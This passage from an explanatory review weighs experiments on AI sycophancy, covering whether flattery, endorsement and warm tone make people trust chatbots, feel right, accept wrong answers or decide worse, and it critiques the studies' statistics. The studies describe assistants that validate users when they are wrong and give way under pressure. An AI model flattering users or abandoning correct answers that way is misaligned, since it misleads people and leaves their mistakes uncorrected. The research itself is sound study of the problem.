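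So "frequently" is too strong, but it is still informative that people praised the two assistants' objectivity about equally often. If they had recognised that the endorsing assistant was biased, they should have praised its objectivity less often than the critical one's. As Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, the count misses anyone who thought the assistant was objective but didn't write it down. More than nine in ten people didn't mention objectivity, so we don't know whether they thought the assistant was objective.

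The researchers had also fixed the critical assistant's verdict in advance in the live chats, so it was no fairer than the flattering one. The similar figures are evidence that people have trouble recognising when a verdict was fixed in advance, whether or not it flatters them.

### Does seeming objective make endorsement more persuasive?

Agreement could influence people more if they mistake it for objectivity. The main evidence comes from study 2b, in which Cheng and colleagues attributed the same replies to either an AI or a person. Compared with criticism, endorsement raised participants' ratings of how right they were by 1.55 points and lowered their intention to make amends by 1.04 points.

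Sycophancy's effects on rightness and repair were both larger among people who rated the adviser as more objective (interaction coefficients of 0.72 and −0.52, respectively). Cheng and colleagues conclude that perceived objectivity amplifies these effects.

But participants gave these ratings after reading the reply, so their first opinions could produce the same pattern even if objectivity had no influence. Suppose that, before reading any reply, half the participants think the man who announced the pregnancy was in the right and would rate him 5, while the other half would rate him 3. Suppose also that endorsement raises everyone's rating and criticism lowers it, each by half a point, and that people call a reply objective when it matches their first opinion.

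| First opinion | Rating after endorsement | Rating after criticism |
|---|---|---|
| In the right (5.0) | 5.5, finds the reply objective | 4.5, does not |
| In the wrong (3.0) | 3.5, does not | 2.5, finds the reply objective |

In this invented example, endorsement makes a one-point difference in each row. But among people who found their reply objective, the gap between endorsement and criticism is 5.5 − 2.5 = 3 points, and among those who did not, it is 3.5 − 4.5 = −1. Perceived objectivity seems to amplify the effect, but only because it has sorted people by what they thought beforehand. The true pattern in study 2b may be partly causal, but the published coefficients cannot show how much.

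The human and AI labels avoid this problem because the researchers assigned them at random. The labels changed trust but not rightness or repair, but this result doesn't settle the question because they probably changed more than one belief. People often think machines are more objective than humans but trust them less as advisers. If the AI label had both effects, the two could have cancelled out and left the reply's influence unchanged.

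A better test would change how objective the assistant seems before anyone reads its advice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* comes close. One group saw a banner above the chat throughout, warning that the AI "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". This group rated the assistant 0.11 standard deviations lower on objectivity and 0.18 lower on moral trust than people who saw no banner. Their rightness judgement was 0.08 lower, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.03.

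The researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 standard deviations was the smallest effect of interest. The interval extends past that, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful reduction in how right people felt. It also provides little evidence about the role of perceived objectivity, because the banner lowered it by only 0.11. Even if that whole drop had carried over to how right people felt, the result would have been consistent with the data.

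The same paper cites 2010 marketing research by Chan and Sengupta, which suggests that flattery can keep shaping people's behaviour even after they recognise it as insincere. But the banner experiment mostly shows how hard it is to recognise flattery in the first place. People who saw a plain warning throughout the conversation found the assistant almost as objective as people who saw no warning.

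## Does flattery or agreement make people rely on wrong answers or decide worse?

Most of the results so far are ratings of how much people trusted an assistant, how right they felt, or whether they meant to apologise. Fewer experiments measure reliance, which is what people do with the advice, such as which answer they submit or how much money they invest. These experiments suggest that a warm tone makes people somewhat more likely to accept an assistant's answer, whether it is right or wrong. Talking to an ordinary, mildly sycophantic assistant seems to improve decisions compared with no conversation, but making the assistant more sycophantic removes most of its influence.

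### Three measures that can disagree

Researchers may measure whether a person's final answer matches a wrong answer from the assistant, whether the person switched to that answer, or how accurate people are after the advice. Suppose 100 people answer a question with two options, and half get it right. One assistant tells everybody the wrong answer, and half of those who had been right switch to it. Another assistant tells each person that their own answer is correct, and nobody changes their answer.

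| Out of 100 people | Assistant gives everyone the wrong answer | Assistant agrees with everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matches the assistant's | 75 | 100 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 25 | 0 |
| Correct before the advice | 50 | 50 |
| Correct after the advice | 25 | 50 |

With the agreeable assistant, 50 people kept a mistake that an honest assistant might have corrected. Researchers would miss this harm if they counted only switched answers or falls in accuracy. To detect it, they need to record what people thought at the start and compare them with people who got better advice.

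### Following an adviser you doubt

Trust and reliance can diverge because trust is a matter of degree, while people usually either accept an answer or reject it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. On the first four, the assistant argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

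In the second of the four experiments, the 128 students never learned which answers were correct. Afterwards they rated the always-wrong assistant as making incorrect statements more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Yet they adopted the always-wrong assistant's answer to the last question almost as often as the always-right one's (89% against 90%).

That can be a reasonable choice. The student felt unsure about the last question, with an average confidence of 23% on a scale where zero means a pure guess, or roughly a 60% chance of being right. Someone that unsure should follow any adviser they expect to be right more often than that. If they lose trust and lower their estimate of the adviser's accuracy from 95% to 65%, they should still follow the advice, and should stop only if the estimate falls below about 60%.

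The third experiment ended with the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. Without feedback, 48% gave up their correct answer after talking to the always-wrong assistant, compared with 38% for an assistant that had been right until then. The difference could be due to chance. When students saw the correct answer after each question, 21% gave up their answer after talking to the always-wrong assistant and 67% after talking to the previously right one, so they learned whether to trust the assistant. People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel rarely get such feedback.

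Jones and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label flattery and other features in 3,563 conversations, but they did not vary flattery. When an AI adviser disagreed with a participant, the odds that the participant would adopt its answer were 2.49 times as high if its first message contained flattery. If 70% adopted the answer without flattery, that ratio implies about 85% would with it.

The estimate controls for the length of the participant's opening message and for whether it was a question or a disagreement. Even so, a model may flatter people who already sound persuadable. Such correlations can be misleading. In the same data, phrases like "that's a common thought" were associated with failure to persuade, perhaps because advisers used them on people who were resisting. This association disappeared once the researchers controlled for resistance and the other features. They say that showing that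 flattery has an effect would require random assignment.

An assistant can persuade people without flattery. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 in the fourth experiment, flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions. It still persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it on their first question.

### The same facts in a warmer voice

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) assigned tone at random and controlled whether the advice was right. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4.1, and could also search the web or consult other chatbots. Each participant received three correct answers and three incorrect ones. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer is bottlenose dolphins, but some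 participants received a chatbot answer of Asian elephants.

The researchers generated neutral answers, then had the model rewrite them warmly. Every warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional language, and closed with a cheerful offer to explore the topic further. Participants had not stated an opinion, so the answers contained no endorsement. The experiment thus tests a flattering tone almost by itself, although it does not separate praise from warmth. Participants noticed the difference, rating the warm chatbot 5.66 for warmth on a seven-point scale and the neutral one 4.78.

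The table gives the effect of the warm tone as an odds ratio, where 1 means no effect. The intervals come from the published coefficients and standard errors.

| Outcome | Odds ratio for warm tone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the chatbot's answer when it is wrong | 2.1 | 1.1 to 3.9 |
| Accepting the chatbot's answer when it is right | 1.9 | 0.97 to 3.8 |
| Answering correctly when the chatbot is wrong | 0.75 | 0.42 to 1.35 |
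| Answering correctly across all six questions | 1.2 | 0.89 to 1.6 |

If a person has a 40% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot, the first row implies a chance of about 58% with the warm one. The interval is 42% to 72%, so the effect could be anything from trivial to very large.

Yazan and colleagues stress that warmth significantly increased agreement only when the chatbot was wrong (p = 0.030, against 0.057 when it was right), but the two effects are almost the same size, and the researchers report no test of the difference. A simpler reading is that a warm tone made people readier to accept whatever the chatbot said. This would hurt them when it was wrong and help them when it was right, which fits the lack of a clear effect on accuracy. Outside the experiment, whether warmth helps or hurts overall would depend on how often the assistant makes mistakes.

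Accuracy also measures reliance on the chatbot less precisely than acceptance does. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose one of the other two wrong ones.

The evidence that warmth had any effect is fairly weak. When the researchers analysed right and wrong answers together, the effect on acceptance was smaller and no longer significant (p = 0.077). Their models also adjust for opinions participants gave after seeing the chatbot's answer, such as how hard the question was for a chatbot. If a warm answer makes a chatbot seem more capable, this adjustment could hide part of the effect. The researchers also excluded people who accepted all six answers and finished in under five minutes. Some of them were probably not paying attention, but others may have been the people who relied on the chatbot most.

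A warm tone might have its effect by making people less likely to check the chatbot's answers. The researchers recorded which web pages participants opened and found no significant effect of tone, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule one out. The odds ratio for visiting ordinary websites could be as low as 0.1 or as high as 3. Checking seems to have been mostly a habit, since 82 people visited such sites for every question and 63 for none. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven people mentioned its manner, and four of them counted it against the chatbot.

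### Choices with money at stake

The trivia chatbot introduced mistakes itself, but sycophancy more often means going along with the user's mistakes. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* is the broadest test of how that affects people's choices. Most of its 30 decisions involved real money. In one, participants had $3 and could send some of it to a stranger, knowing that the amount sent would double but might get lost on the way. In another, they calculated a tax bill.

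After participants stated their leaning, the researchers randomly assigned them to no chat, a default chat or a more sycophantic chat. Everyone experienced all three during the experiment. The chats lasted up to four minutes and used GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The prompt for the more sycophantic chat added an instruction to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

Without a chat, people who leaned towards a higher number chose a number 1.03 standard deviations higher than people who leaned towards a lower one. The table gives the change each chat made, in standard deviations. A negative number in the last column means the two groups moved closer together.

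| | People leaning high | People leaning low | Gap between them (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default chat | −0.113 | +0.103 | −0.216 (−0.285 to −0.147) |
| More sycophantic chat | −0.012 | +0.021 | −0.033 (−0.104 to 0.038) |

The default chat moved both camps away from their initial leaning, closing about a fifth of the gap between them. For the more sycophantic chat, the interval rules out an average widening of more than about 4% of the original gap. Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% had predicted that the default chat would instead push the camps apart.

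Most of these decisions depend on personal preferences, so moving closer together is not always an improvement. In the tasks with a correct answer, however, the default chat made people more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations.

The researchers also asked how sure people were that their best choice lay on one side of a given threshold. On this measure, the default chat brought the two camps 0.05 standard deviations closer, which could be chance (p = 0.18). It did not make people noticeably surer of their first inclination, but they became more confident that their final choice was best for them, including in tasks where nobody could check whether it was.

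#### Did extra sycophancy do harm?

Compared with no chat, the more sycophantic assistant did not detectably worsen choices on average. Compared with the default assistant, it left the two camps 0.18 standard deviations further apart, stated fewer facts and gave the correct answer less often in the tasks that had one. Its users mostly missed out on help, like the 50 people whose mistakes the agreeable assistant did not correct. The average also hides a difference between models, since GPT-4o still brought the camps closer together under the sycophantic instruction and GPT-5.2 did not.

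This comparison cannot separate tone from content either, because the added instruction changed both. It raised the share of arguments that supported the user's leaning from 62% to 77%, and it made the chatbot more agreeable and more flattering in all 30 tasks. Across tasks and conversations, the share of supporting arguments was the best predictor of people's choices, and flattery was the worst. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the political experiments, in which one-sided facts hardened opinions and approval without facts had little effect.

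Results from other tasks are less reassuring. In Batista and Griffiths's number game, people who used an ordinary chatbot rarely found the rule. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, novices repairing machine-learning programs relied too much on a highly sycophantic assistant and performed poorly, partly because it reinforced their misconceptions. Someone dividing $3 with a stranger can benefit from almost any consideration they had overlooked, but a novice who has misdiagnosed a faulty program needs to be told that the diagnosis is wrong, which a sycophantic assistant is least likely to do.

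### Less liked, with no worse results

An assistant's manner can also change how much people like it without visibly changing what they do. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an "objective" one, the default with no special instructions, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one. In one study, 200 people discussed a four-day working week, a ban on single-use plastics and the moderation of social media. In the other, 198 people drafted two emails, such as a complaint about the wrong headphones, and revised them after feedback from the assistant.

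| Version | Model's accuracy under pressure | Discussions that changed an opinion | Discussions that lowered confidence | Average improvement in emails (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% | 0.34 |
| Default | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% | 0.24 |

The accuracy figures are for the model, not the participants, and come from a separate test in which a user kept pressing for a wrong answer. Without that pressure, all four versions of the model scored between 53% and 54% on a general-knowledge test. The policy discussions had no correct answers, so this study could not measure whether people accepted wrong ones. The "gap" in its title is between the model's score on one task and people's ratings of it on other tasks.

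On five-point scales, people who discussed policy with the objective assistant rated it 0.78 points lower than the default for respect (interval 0.53 to 1.03), 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Neither sycophantic version was rated significantly higher than the default. In the decision experiment, people found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. Today's default assistants may already be about as agreeable as most users want.

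People's behavior differed much less. They changed their opinions about equally often with every version of the assistant. People who got feedback from the objective assistant added about 15 words to each email, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic one, but their final emails were no better. After adjusting for the quality of the first draft, the objective group's emails scored 0.03 points higher than the default group's, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.18. Since feedback improved the emails by only 0.30 points on average, the study could have missed a difference that mattered.

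#### What the instructions changed

People may have disliked the objective assistant for reasons other than its cool tone. Besides leaving out praise, it had to point out mistakes and flawed assumptions and hold its position under pressure, where the mildly sycophantic assistant gave way. Any of these differences may have made people feel less respected.

The instructions also told the objective assistant to admit uncertainty, with phrases such as "I am not certain, but", and the mildly sycophantic one to keep such phrases to a minimum. This could explain some of the lower trust. It could also explain why discussions with the objective assistant lowered people's confidence more often than discussions with the default did, since people may become less sure when an adviser voices doubt. The difference in how often confidence fell is uncertain, because the overall test narrowly missed significance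 after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056).

The researchers acknowledge that they did not control agreement and conversational style separately. The lower ratings therefore do not show that people want a warmer tone. The similar rates of opinion change also do not show that tone has no influence, because an assistant's friendliness and its arguments could have had opposite effects on people's opinions.
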